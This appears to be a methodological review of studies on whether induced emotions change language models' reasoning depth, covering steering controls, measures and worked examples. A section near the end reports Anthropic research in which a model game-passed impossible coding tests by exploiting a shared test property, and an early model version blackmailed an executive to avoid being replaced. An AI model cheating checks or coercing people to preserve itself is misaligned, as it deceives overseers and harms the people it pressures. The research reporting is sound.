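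Wu and colleagues also found that the effect of steering rose with strength and then fell, as stronger steering degraded the output. A researcher who tries many strengths and reports only the most striking result will find effects too easily. Wu and colleagues avoided this by using some concepts to choose the strength and layer, and others to measure the effect.

The usual control is a random direction of the same length. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), adding a direction for using analogies raised one score for a model's writing to 3.94, while random directions left it at about 3.22. Subtracting the analogy direction lowered a related score from 3.22 to 2.41, which is further evidence that the direction itself caused the changes.

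Random directions are an easy control to beat. Squared overlap measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that a random direction in a hidden state of $d$ numbers has an expected squared overlap of $1/d$ with any fixed direction. With 4,000 numbers, that is 0.00025. A random direction therefore probably misses most of what the model uses to represent any given thing. Beating it shows only that the sadness direction isn't meaningless.

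Ferrara used two stronger controls. Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so he rescaled the random directions until they changed the model's next-word probabilities as much as the pain direction did, to within about 3 per cent. He also steered with directions for ocean, bread and music. If sadness makes a model check its work more than "ocean" does at a similar level of disruption, the presence of a vivid concept is not enough to explain the extra checking.

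Researchers should also include a direction for a thinking style as a comparison. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found directions that make reasoning models backtrack more or express more uncertainty, with no emotion involved. A sadness direction might increase backtracking because it partly overlaps with the backtracking direction. Researchers can subtract the overlap and see whether the extra backtracking disappears while the sad tone remains. If it does, that would show how the effect arises, though an affective state might work through the same direction. Comparing the two directions on other tasks is more useful, because an operative affective state should affect several unrelated tasks, while there is little reason to expect a direction for backtracking alone to change how the model treats bets.

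Even with these controls, a model steered towards sadness writes sad words in its reasoning trace, and those words could affect the rest of its reasoning. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, held the words fixed. A model first wrote passages about two meaningless "zones" with no steering. The researchers then had it process the same passages again, steered it only during the passages about one zone, and switched the steering off before it chose between the zones. The text was identical in every condition, so any difference in its choices had to come from the stored results of the model's earlier computation. In five of the seven models, the steering reliably affected the choice, and random directions had much smaller effects.

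A test of style could use the same method. Researchers would steer the model towards sadness while it reads the library text, switch the steering off, and then give it the seating puzzle. Berg and Kaiser's own result is limited evidence about affective states, because the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. The model seems to have stored something about the zone rather than its own condition. Stored information about the zone would be less likely to explain a change in how the model solves an unrelated puzzle.

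### Measures of style

Researchers can use the gap between a model's ratings of strong and weak arguments to test for a change of style, much as they can with people. The arguments should be new, so that the model can't have seen them in training, and the weak ones should match the strong ones in length, tone and use of statistics.

Researchers can measure checking by labeling each sentence of a reasoning trace. Venhoff and colleagues used six labels, including deduction, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking, and had another language model apply them. Reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per answer, compared with 14.4 for ordinary models, and a larger share of their sentences expressed uncertainty or backtracked.

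Studies should report both the number of checks and their share of the trace, because one can rise while the other falls. If a model writes 6 checks in 30 sentences and then 8 checks in 60 sentences, the count has risen, but the share has fallen from 20 to 13 per cent.

Emotional traces are also hard to label. In an example from Tak and colleagues, a model steered towards fear wrote that it was shaking and then added "Wait, no, that's not right". The model was taking back a remark about itself, not reconsidering a step of the problem, but a labeller could mistake this for backtracking. Labellers should count only the steps that return to the task, and as far as a trace's wording allows, they shouldn't know which condition it came from.

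Measuring exploration requires a task in which the model chooses repeatedly and learns the payoff of each choice. Ho and colleagues used four decks of cards and gave every emotional condition the same series of payoffs, so that none had better luck. They also shuffled the order of the decks, in case the model tended to choose whichever came first.

The number of different options a model tries is only a rough measure of exploration, because a model that chooses at random will also try all of them. Suppose two decks have paid the same on average, but the model has tried one 20 times and the other only twice. A model that explores should favour the less familiar deck, while a model choosing at random will pick each about half the time.

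When a model chooses between bets, the measure is how closely its choices follow expected value, which is the average amount a bet would pay if someone took it many times. The second worked example below shows how to estimate this measure.

### Written steps that don't affect the answer

The length of a reasoning trace is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how deeply a model has analysed a problem. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested whether the individual steps in a trace affect the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, had the model answer at that point, and recorded how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too. If these two changes in confidence are $N$ and $M$, the score for the step is

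$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |M|\right)$$

The second test is needed because a step may repeat information the model can get elsewhere in the trace. In an invented example, altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 90 to 88 per cent when the earlier steps are intact, but from 60 to 20 per cent when they are altered. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.40, which is 0.21. The first test alone would give 0.02, making the step look almost useless.

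On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did over 30 per cent of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues found that a model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its traces. Some of the low-scoring steps were checks. Sometimes the model had written a correct check but still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered steps before it.

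A model that writes twice as many checks after a sad story may therefore have done no more checking that mattered.

The scores are also an imperfect measure of depth. A careful model might notice a wrong number in its trace and ignore it, and the step would get a low score because of that care. The method relies on changing numbers, and a seating puzzle has few, so researchers would have to swap names instead. A simpler test is to plant a mistake in the model's working and see whether the model corrects it. This resembles counting the contradictions a juror notices.

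### Outputs that fail

Steered models sometimes produce nothing, repeat themselves, or keep writing until they reach a length limit. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models to reason at longer or shorter length. Steering towards longer answers lengthened them gradually until they began to run on to the limit. Steering towards shorter answers reduced their length by at most 12 to 30 per cent before the models began to return empty ones.

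Leaving out failures can make a model's style seem to change when it hasn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model solves 60 easy puzzles with 4 checks each and 40 hard ones with 10 each, an average of 6.4 checks per puzzle. Steering makes it fail all the hard puzzles but doesn't change how it solves the easy ones. The average for solved puzzles falls to 4, and the model appears to have become less careful.

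Bhandari and Wade measured length only in completed answers, but they treated the failure rate as a main result too. When they calculated how much steering had changed the length, they also excluded any steering strength at which more than a tenth of the answers failed. A study of emotion should take similar precautions and compare the conditions on the same puzzles. If the sadness direction causes many more failures than the control directions, it may be damaging the model more, and a difference in style could be part of that damage.

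Some apparent failures come from the scoring. When Bhandari and Wade corrected the program that read the models' final answers, the scores of 1,644 items changed. A task can also give steering too little chance to affect the answer. They found that steering only the last position in the text had no visible effect on a multiple-choice test that the model answered in a single step, but steering every position reduced accuracy from 80 to 36 per cent.

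### A worked example with arguments

The ratings in this example are invented. A model reads one of three texts, then rates strong and weak arguments for a new bus route on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Opening text | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.75 |
| Description of sadness | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 5.35 |
| Sad induction | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.10 |

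The description lowers both ratings by 0.4, so the gap between them stays the same. The model has become less favourable to the bus route but no better at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. This is a change in content, which content priming can easily explain.

The sad induction also lowers the average rating, but it lowers the ratings of weak arguments much more than those of strong ones, so the gap between them is 0.9 wider than with either of the other texts. Closer reading would produce this pattern, and the concept of sadness alone did not produce it.

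The uncertainty in the 0.9 depends on the number of ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and there are 200 in each group, the 95 per cent range for the change in the gap is about 0.5 to 1.3. With 20 in each group, it is about −0.4 to 2.2, which includes zero. The ratings should also cover many different arguments, because having the model rate the same strong and weak argument 200 times would show precisely how it treats only those two, which might be unusual.

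The gap could also widen because the model has started to use more of the rating scale. Researchers could check this by having it rate something that requires no close reading, such as the length of several messages. If sadness also widens the gap between long and short messages, the wider gap for arguments is weak evidence of more analytical thinking. The model might also have taken the sad story as a request for a more critical review. The note about text pasted by mistake would help rule this out.

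### A worked example with bets

Tak and colleagues offered models a choice between a certain amount and a gamble, and fitted a curve to their choices. If the gamble pays $G$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, and the certain amount is $S$, then the difference in expected value is $\Delta EV = pG - S$. The chance that the model takes the gamble is

$$P(\text{gamble}) = \sigma(\tau\,\Delta EV + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

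The number $\tau$ measures how strongly the choice depends on the expected values, which make no difference if $\tau$ is 0. The number $b$ is a general leaning towards the gamble if it is positive and towards the certain amount if it is negative.

Suppose the certain amount is 10 dollars. An even chance of 24 dollars is worth 12 on average, so $\Delta EV$ is 2. An even chance of 16 dollars is worth 8, so $\Delta EV$ is −2. The table shows how often a model would take each gamble for some invented values of $\tau$ and $b$.

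| Model | Good gamble ($\Delta EV = 2$) | Bad gamble ($\Delta EV = -2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the induction: $\tau = 0.5$, $b = 0$ | 73% | 27% |
| More cautious: $\tau = 0.5$, $b = -1$ | 50% | 12% |
| Less responsive to value: $\tau = 0.2$, $b = 0$ | 60% | 40% |

The cautious model takes fewer gambles, both good and bad. It is indifferent when the gamble is worth 2 dollars more than the certain amount, since $-b/\tau = 2$. The less responsive model turns down more good gambles and accepts more bad ones, but it still gambles half the time overall, so counting only the total number of gambles would show no change.

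Comparing percentages can be misleading here. The difference between the good and bad gamble falls from 46 to 38 percentage points in the cautious model, although $\tau$ is the same. Researchers can avoid this by using the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \tau\,\Delta EV + b$$

On this scale, the two gambles differ by $4\tau$, which is 2 for the original and cautious models and 0.8 for the less responsive one.

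A fall in $\tau$ might mean that the model has stopped weighing the amounts and is using a shortcut, but it might also be noise. Suppose the original model chooses in its usual way 43 per cent of the time and picks at random otherwise. It will take the good gamble 60 per cent of the time and the bad one 40 per cent, like the model with a $\tau$ of 0.2. The two models differ when the choice is easy. If the choice is between an even chance of 60 dollars and a certain 10, the model with a $\tau$ of 0.2 gambles 98 per cent of the time, while the one that often picks at random gambles only 71 per cent of the time. Studies should therefore include some bets in which one option is clearly better.

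Even a smooth fall in $\tau$ could come from poor arithmetic. To show that a model has adopted a shortcut, researchers need to find the shortcut, which would produce a pattern in the model's choices that random errors would not. For instance, if a model gambles whenever the prize exceeds 50 dollars, the size of the prize predicts its choices better than the expected value does.

Models can also fail to do the task. In a related test by Tak and colleagues, one model mostly followed the order of the options, which made it seem to have no preference between known and unknown odds. Another, steered towards fear, repeated that the question was unclear until its trace ran out. It then gave an answer, which anyone who hadn't seen the trace would have counted as a decision.

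The way a model produces its answers also affects what $\tau$ means. Tak and colleagues always took the model's most probable next word, so a model would normally give the same answer to the same prompt. The variation in their curves came from changing the wording and the amounts. A low $\tau$ in such a study may mean that the model's choices depend heavily on the bet's wording.

### A checklist for judging studies

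Few studies will satisfy every item. If a study fails the second, content priming could explain its result, and if it fails the seventh, any apparent change of style is hard to trust.

1. Did the control conditions use text of the same length, or steering that disrupted the model equally?
2. Did the researchers test the concept of the emotion separately from the induction?
3. Did they compare two emotions of the same valence and say in advance how the effects should differ?
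4. Did a plain instruction to be careful change the measure?
5. Is there evidence that the induction worked, apart from the model's own report and the change of style?
6. Does the measure separate how the model reached its answer from how favourable the answer was, and does it avoid relying on trace length?
7. How many outputs failed in each condition, and how did the analysis treat them?
8. Did the effect appear on several unrelated tasks that the researchers had not used to choose their settings?

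## Reasoning depth and shortcuts in models with induced emotion

Four studies from 2026 are relevant to whether an induced emotion changes how carefully a language model reasons. Only one directly measured reliance on a shortcut, and it found no effect. The others measured accuracy, planning or cheating, which can change for reasons largely unrelated to thinking style.

### Stereotypes under anger and sadness

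Tak and colleagues, including Schwarz, gave language models twelve kinds of task on which, according to earlier research, an unrelated emotion changes people's decisions. Five involve bets, prices or waiting for money. The others cover stereotyping, persuasion, moral judgement, legal blame, welfare and two games about sharing money.

Most of the results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model that writes a reasoning trace. The researchers repeated the tasks on the larger Qwen3-8B, on Olmo3-7B and on two Llama 3.1 models. The Qwen models can run without the trace, and Olmo3 comes in one version that reasons and one that doesn't, so the researchers could check whether an emotion's effect depends on the trace. All of these models are much weaker than the leading ones of 2026.

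The researchers induced emotion by prompting and by steering. The prompts told the model to pretend to be a person with the emotion, usually gave examples of emotional text, and set the emotion's strength with words such as "highly". For steering, the researchers derived a direction from texts labeled by emotion, scaled it to a set length and added it to the model's hidden states as it wrote. That length was 35 in the main experiments on Qwen3-4B, 80 to 100 for Qwen3-8B and 8 to 10 for Olmo3-7B. Hidden states differ in length between models, so these numbers don't show which model was steered most strongly.

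The stereotyping test adapts the human experiments on anger and sadness. In one case, a professor accuses a student of adding a section to an exam after getting it back. Two facts support the professor, including slightly darker ink in the disputed section, and two support the student, including a photograph of a draft with similar wording. One more sentence offers a shortcut by mentioning that the student is on academic probation for missing deadlines. In other cases, the extra sentence makes the accused look innocent. The model then rates from 1 to 5 how strongly it agrees that the accused did it.

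If $S$ is that rating, the index of reliance on the cue is

$$I = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the cue suggests guilt} \\ 6 - S & \text{if the cue suggests innocence} \end{cases}$$

Invented ratings show why this is a good measure. A neutral model gives an average rating of 3.4 when the cue suggests guilt and 2.6 when it suggests innocence, so the index is 3.4 for both kinds of case. If anger makes the model half a point harsher, the ratings rise to 3.9 and 3.1. The index is then 3.9 when the cue suggests guilt and 2.9 when it suggests innocence, so its average is still 3.4. But if anger makes the model rely more on the cue, the ratings become 3.9 and 2.1, and the index rises to 3.9 for both. As long as the two kinds of case are equally common, the average index measures how much the model relies on the cue as a shortcut, regardless of how harsh it is overall.

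Neither anger nor sadness reliably changed the index in Qwen3-4B, whether the researchers prompted the model or steered it. For sadness, this matches the human results, where sad people stereotyped about as much as people in a neutral mood. Angry people stereotyped more, so the lack of a reliable anger effect in the model is more informative.

Tak and colleagues suggest that deliberation explains the result. Anger and sadness supposedly change how much people rely on shortcuts, but a model that always writes out its reasoning may analyse every case whatever the emotion, like the motivated students in the coloured-paper experiment. If so, anger should increase reliance on the cue when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. But the researchers report little sign of the expected difference between anger and sadness in any model family, and some of the models they compared did not write out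 their reasoning. In an appendix, they also suggest that training models to follow instructions and behave safely makes them less likely to use such cues.

Neither explanation has strong support. The models without a trace often did the tasks badly, and several barely responded to how much a bet was worth. If a model hardly follows a task, a change in how it does the task will be hard to see. The training-based explanation predicts that even a neutral model gives the cue little weight. Researchers could check this by reporting how far the cue moves the neutral model's ratings, as well as how far emotion changes the index. If a neutral model ignores the cue, anger could still make it use the cue, but sadness could not make it rely on the cue any less.

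The cases might also fail to reveal a real difference in reasoning depth. Because the facts are equally balanced, a model that works through them carefully still has no verdict and may base its decision on the probation, as a model that skips the facts would. A better case would have strong evidence on one side and a cue pointing to the other, since a careful model would then follow the evidence.

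The prompts may also have weakened any effect by making the cause of the emotion obvious, so Tak and colleagues propose subtler inductions. Steering avoids this problem because it gives the model no explanation for the emotion.

### Kinder and harsher judgements

The welfare task adapts Small and Lerner's experiment, in which sad people favoured more help than angry people did. Tak and colleagues described people in need, such as a patient who must find 225 dollars for home oxygen, and asked whether public assistance should rise or fall. Prompting Qwen3-4B with either emotion had no consistent effect. Steering it towards sadness increased the help it recommended, but so did steering it towards anger. Anger often increased the recommended help in other model families too.

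Tak and colleagues wonder whether their anger direction mixes anger at a person with moral outrage. That is possible, but two unpleasant emotions would also have similar effects if valence spreads. Steering of that strength in any direction might even have raised the ratings. Steering in random directions would have tested this, but the researchers compared the steered models only with unsteered ones.

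Even a match with the human result would have been weak evidence about depth of thought. In people, the evidence was that a second task removed the difference between the emotions. The closest equivalent in a model would be a difference between sadness and anger that appears only when the reasoning trace is on.

The persuasion task tests whether an emotion makes people more receptive to appeals that match it. In the original research, this happened mainly among people who enjoy thinking hard. Other people supported a policy more when they were sad, regardless of how the appeal was written. Tak and colleagues gave models proposals such as a 1 per cent increase in a city's sales tax, with either three sad reasons (old people might go without heating) or three infuriating ones (people might cheat public systems). Qwen3-4B supported the proposals more under sadness than under anger, and matching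 the reasons to the emotion made little difference. This pattern was among the most consistent results across the models.

Tak and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B resembled people who don't enjoy thinking hard, even though it wrote out its reasoning. The resemblance doesn't show that the model reasoned superficially, because the test measures how favourable the model is and doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. A model could weigh each reason carefully and still be more generous when steered towards sadness.

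Their measure of matching has a further problem. Let $R_{m,f}$ be the model's support when the induced emotion is $m$ and the appeal is of type $f$. The researchers calculated one index for each emotion and tested each against zero:

$$M_{\text{sad}} = R_{\text{sad},\text{sad}} - R_{\text{sad},\text{angry}}, \qquad M_{\text{angry}} = R_{\text{angry},\text{angry}} - R_{\text{angry},\text{sad}}$$

If the sad reasons are better, a model might rate the sad appeals 4.0 and the angry appeals 3.5 whatever its emotion. $M_{\text{sad}}$ is then 0.5 and $M_{\text{angry}}$ is −0.5, so sadness appears to produce matching and anger its opposite. Their sum is zero, which correctly indicates that emotion made no difference, so researchers should test the sum. Content priming could easily explain even a positive sum, since an active concept of sadness could make sad reasons seem weightier.

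In the moral task, models rated how wrong various acts were and how much harm they did. Inducing disgust made the models condemn the acts more, but their condemnation still rose with perceived harm, much as before. This looks like a change in the content of their judgments rather than in how responsive they were to the details of each case.

Anger made Qwen3-4B recommend more severe punishment in the legal cases. In some models, switching off the reasoning trace weakened, removed or reversed the effect of steering on blame and punishment. Writing out the reasoning therefore doesn't protect a model from an induced emotion, and may be part of how the emotion influences the answer. Written reasoning could still keep the amount of analysis constant, as Tak and colleagues suggest for stereotyping, even as the model focuses on different considerations.

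Sadness and disgust also made most models more likely to reject an unfair share of money, as they do in people. The researchers suggest that this result may be so consistent because the game is famous and is described in the training data. If so, the models have learned what sad people do in that game, and behaving the same way is weak evidence of emotion.

### Traces about an emotion and traces in its tone

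Prompted models often treated the emotion as part of the assignment. In one example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B was told to show fear and asked which of two actions was morally better. One was certain to save one life, and the other would save three or five. The model calculated that the second action would save 3.5 lives on average. It then went back and forth over whether the fear should affect a moral judgement. Despite this calculation, it chose to save one life because it was supposed to be frightened.

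In another example, Qwen3-8B was offered a choice between 20 and 30 dollars. With no emotion induced, it reasoned at length about whether an AI can prefer money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the 30 dollars anyway. When the prompt called for anger, it reasoned about what an angry person would do and settled on indifference. When the researchers steered it towards anger, it generated a complaint about how simple the question was and chose the 30 dollars as "the obvious choice".

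The steered trace fits the certainty account, because the model sounds angry and sure of itself and doesn't agonise. But 30 dollars is the obvious choice, and the neutral model's long trace contributed little to its answer. A single trace can't show whether anger generally makes a model check less, and Tak and colleagues use these traces only to illustrate what the inductions do.

The researchers compare the prompted model to someone who reasons about how a frightened person would act, and the steered model to someone who simulates the fright. The comparison fits the tone of the traces, but an active concept of fear can produce that tone as well as a state of fear can. When the researchers steered the model only while it wrote its trace, and not while it wrote its answer, its choices in the money tasks shifted in broadly the same way. Much of the influence therefore seems to pass through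 the trace, either through the emotional words the model writes or through the altered activations behind them. Berg and Kaiser's method, which keeps the words fixed, could distinguish these two possibilities.

### Accuracy on ordinary tests

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* found that most emotional sentences placed before a test question changed models' accuracy very little. If emotion made models much more careless, their scores would probably have fallen. The sentences expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, and the six tests covered mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense, social situations and a mixture of hard reasoning problems. Results varied most on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt.

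The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems that four models solved when the emotional sentence came first.

| Model | No emotion | Sad sentence | Angry sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97 | 95.42 | 94.77 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67 | 93.77 | 92.87 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00 | 94.82 | 94.62 |
| Qwen3 | 93.93 | 94.14 | 93.78 |

All four models did better after a sad sentence than after an angry one, by an average of 0.5 percentage points. We would expect a difference in this direction if sadness encouraged analysis and anger encouraged shortcuts. But the average difference falls to 0.3 points when the sentence is in the middle of the question and to zero when it comes at the end. The comparison was also made after the results were known, so it is at most a reason to run a larger test. The added sentences had a small effect compared with rewriting the question itself in an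 emotional way, which lowered accuracy by up to nearly 8 points.

A real change in checking could still be hidden in scores like these. Imagine a model whose first answer is right 94 per cent of the time. After a sad sentence, it starts to check every answer, and the checks correct a fifth of its mistakes but also talk it out of 1 per cent of its correct answers. The net change in accuracy is

$$0.06 \times 0.20 - 0.94 \times 0.01 = 0.0026$$

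or about a quarter of a percentage point. The model now checks everything, but its score has barely moved.

The sentences were also a poor way to induce an emotion unrelated to the problem. They expressed the user's feelings, as in "I feel like crying over this mess", and the researchers asked for sentences about the user's attitude to the assistant solving the problem. A model could understand such a sentence without any change in its own state. It might also take anger as a sign that the user wanted a quicker or better answer. The researchers compared these prompts with prompts that had no added sentence, so they can't separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of adding a few words.

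Strengthening the wording from "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" made little further difference on medical questions. Sentences written by human volunteers gave much the same results as the original sentences, which GPT-4o wrote. This comparison used only 219 questions and one model, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

The researchers also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. Its choices did better than the average result of using one emotion for every question. They conclude that emotional wording contains a weak signal that depends on the question. But different questions may suit different openings, whether or not the openings are emotional. Having the program choose among six neutral sentences instead would show how much of the gain comes from emotion.

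Steering produced larger changes in accuracy. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features with only a few active at once. They gave the model pairs of prompts that set the same task but named different emotions, and selected the features that differed most between the two. They steered with those features, scaling each change to the length of the hidden state.

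To check the induction, the researchers had the model continue stories and used a separate program to estimate the valence, arousal and dominance of the text. These estimates correlated with the intended values at 0.98, 0.98 and 0.92, respectively. Steering clearly controlled the emotion expressed in the stories, but this doesn't show that the model was in an affective state while solving logic puzzles.

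Accuracy was usually best at moderate settings and worse at the extremes. Compared with neutral steering, the best settings raised accuracy by 3.4 per cent on average for valence, 4.7 per cent for arousal and up to 14.5 per cent for dominance. These are relative gains, so a rise from 57.5 to 60.7 per cent in one set of logic results counts as a 5.6 per cent improvement.

Choosing the best setting after seeing the scores makes some improvement likely by chance. If researchers try six settings that all have the same true accuracy as neutral, and the errors are independent, the best will beat neutral by an average of about $1.27\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 58 per cent, $\sigma$ is about 2.2 points, so the expected lead is about 2.8 points. It is smaller when every setting uses the same questions, because the errors are partly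 shared. The researchers also found similar trends on other tests and in a second model, gpt-oss-20B, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

One of their observations does concern thinking style. They attribute the better results with low dominance on easier tasks to repeated checking, and say that too much deliberation may introduce errors on harder tasks. This resembles the theory that uncertain people examine evidence more closely. But the study didn't count checks, and accuracy alone can't show that extra checking caused the gain.

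### Finished answers and revised plans

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* measures efficiency by the answer validity rate, the share of problems on which the model gives a readable answer before it reaches a fixed length limit. On tasks with a correct answer, the rate was 33.1 per cent higher with positive than with negative valence. The researchers interpret the higher rate as more active reasoning.

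The validity rate can't measure reasoning depth, because careful and careless reasoning can each raise or lower it. A model that checks every possible seating and runs out of space on 30 puzzles in 100 would score 70 per cent, while one that guesses after two sentences and always finishes would score 100. A damaged model that repeats a sentence until it reaches the limit on 30 puzzles in 100 would also score 70. The researchers themselves attribute a high rate under extreme arousal to the model ending its reasoning too soon, and a low rate in the safety tests to the model saying that it can't answer.

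The validity rate may also affect the accuracy results. If an unreadable answer counts as wrong, a setting that makes the model finish more often will raise accuracy even if the model reasons no better.

Replanning is a more promising measure of style. The researchers built an agent, a system that completes a task in several steps, from three modules: a planner that proposes what to do, a decider that accepts the plan or sends it back, and an executor that carries it out. Compared with neutral, a slightly negative valence increased the share of plans that the executor could carry out by 33.2 per cent. That share was 79.8 per cent higher, on average, with positive dominance than with negative dominance. Replanning was least common with a valence of +6, where it fell by 23.2 per cent, and with an arousal of +3, where it fell by 46.0 per cent.

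A gloomy model that keeps rejecting its plans fits both Schwarz's theory and the feedback account. But rejecting a plan involves judging it, and mood-congruent content could make those judgements harsher without making them more careful.

To separate the two, researchers could give the decider equal numbers of good and bad plans. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Decider | Good plans rejected | Bad plans rejected | All plans rejected |
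|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Harsher | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| More careful | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The harsher and the more careful decider both send back more plans than the neutral one. Only the careful decider is better at telling good plans from bad, because the gap between its rejection rates for bad and good plans is 60 points instead of 40. A study that only counts replanning measures just the last column, so it can't distinguish harshness from care.

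The study's other measure of replanning has a similar weakness. It records how much the executor's confidence rises after a revision, but steering a model towards feeling in control may raise its confidence in any plan.

The agent completed the most tasks with slightly negative valence and slightly positive arousal and dominance. Its success rate at those settings was 16.0, 16.7 and 28.0 per cent above neutral, respectively. By contrast, positive valence had helped the model answer single questions. The researchers explain the agent's scores by saying that difficult tasks benefit from the deeper analysis that comes with low valence. That would fit the human theories, but they did not measure this effect.

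As a control, the researchers steered with randomly chosen features on a set of logic questions. Accuracy varied along the valence scale by 34.1 per cent of its average with the emotion features, by 6.6 per cent when random features replaced half of them, and by 3.4 per cent with only random features.

Most of the variation in the original test seems to have come from extreme settings lowering accuracy. If accuracy averaged about 55 per cent, a range of 34.1 per cent is about 19 percentage points, but the best setting in the logic results was about 3 points above neutral. The control therefore mainly shows that strong steering with the emotion features damages performance more than strong steering with random features does.

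Even a perfect result from this control would not rule out concept activation as an explanation. The researchers picked features that respond when a prompt names a different emotion, which is also how we would look for features that represent emotion concepts. Random features mostly represent neither an emotional state nor a relevant concept, so we would expect them to do little under either explanation. Steering with unrelated concepts, as Ferrara did, would be a harder test.

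### Desperation and cheating

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a more visible change in behavior. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through the model and recorded a direction in its internal activity for each emotion. The directions responded to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a larger and larger dose of the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active.

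The researchers then gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its correct solution proved too slow, the model found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used it to write a fast function that passed the tests but wouldn't work on lists without that property. The "desperate" direction became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed.

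Steering towards "desperate" made cheating more common across a set of such tasks, and steering towards "calm" made it less common. This is evidence that the directions causally affect behaviour. Steering away from "calm" led to cheating with visible outbursts, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the trace read as methodical and showed no sign of emotion.

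The absence of emotional words in those cases rules out the explanation that the model wrote something frantic and then continued in the same tone. Content priming is still possible, because the concept of desperation can influence the model's calculations without appearing in its text. Desperate people often break rules in human writing, so activating that concept may make the model more likely to cheat.

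Cheating also differs from heuristic processing, although people call both shortcuts. A juror who relies on a stereotype skips examining the evidence, whereas Claude had to examine the tests closely to find the property they shared. Desperation seems to have changed what the model would accept as a solution, possibly without reducing how much it analyzed the problem. A seating puzzle or a set of strong and weak arguments would test depth better, because the model would gain nothing by breaking a rule. If steering towards "desperate" made the model worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones, that change would be harder to attribute to the idea that desperate people cheat.

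The same direction also affected how often the model resorted to blackmail. In a test set in a fictional company, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of runs without steering. Steering towards "desperate" raised this rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Anthropic says the released model rarely does this.

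An effect on both programming and blackmail is some evidence of a common internal condition, since separate habits would explain it less well. But the two tasks are related, because in both the model is under pressure and can escape by breaking a rule. A test of an affective state requires unrelated tasks.

Anthropic also found that the directions mostly represent the emotion relevant to what the model is currently writing. While Claude tells a story, they represent the character's emotions, and afterwards they may go back to representing Claude's own. They are therefore less like a mood, which lasts from one activity to the next. They could still play the causal role of an emotion while they are active, and Anthropic calls them "functional emotions" in this sense. It compares the model to a method actor whose understanding of a character's emotions affects the performance, and says that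 none of the findings show whether the model feels anything.

A related experiment suggests that "desperate" doesn't simply make models careless. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) found directions for emotions in a small cybersecurity model made by their own company. Steering towards "calm", "serene" or "desperate" raised the model's score on security exercises by about 2 percentage points in each case, though all three gains were small enough to be chance. If desperation generally made models think less carefully, we would expect it to lower the score while calm raised it. The experiment used a different model from Anthropic's and measured success rather than cheating, so it doesn't test Anthropic's result.

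### The studies against the checklist

None of the four studies describes a control that mentions the emotion without inducing it, or one that simply tells the model to be careful. Content priming therefore remains a possible explanation for every positive result. The lack of an instruction control matters most for the stereotyping test, because nobody knows whether even a direct request for care would have changed the index. The table covers the other items.

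| Item | Tak and colleagues | *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* | *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair control for the induction | No, only neutral models | Partly, random features on one test | No, only questions without a sentence | Partly, "calm" as a contrast |
| Two emotions of the same valence, with a prediction | Yes, anger and sadness | No, it varied three dimensions | Several unpleasant emotions, no prediction | Several emotions in the blackmail test, no prediction |
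| Evidence that the induction worked | Example traces | Emotion expressed in stories | None beyond the wording | Response to matching texts and to the size of an overdose |
| Measure separates style from content | Yes for stereotyping, no for welfare and persuasion | No | No | No |
| Failed outputs | Discussed for some tasks | Included in the validity rate | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Same effect on unrelated tasks | Not for shortcuts | Best settings differed between tasks | No consistent effect | Two tasks with a similar structure |

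The stereotyping test needs the fewest changes to become a good test of thinking style. Researchers could keep its index and its comparison of anger with sadness, but use cases in which the evidence clearly favours one side and the cue favours the other. They could also add the controls listed in the checklist. Running the test with several limits on trace length would help check Tak and colleagues' preferred explanation, that long deliberation hides the effect of anger. If so, the effect should grow as the limit gets shorter.

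## Exploration in models with induced emotion

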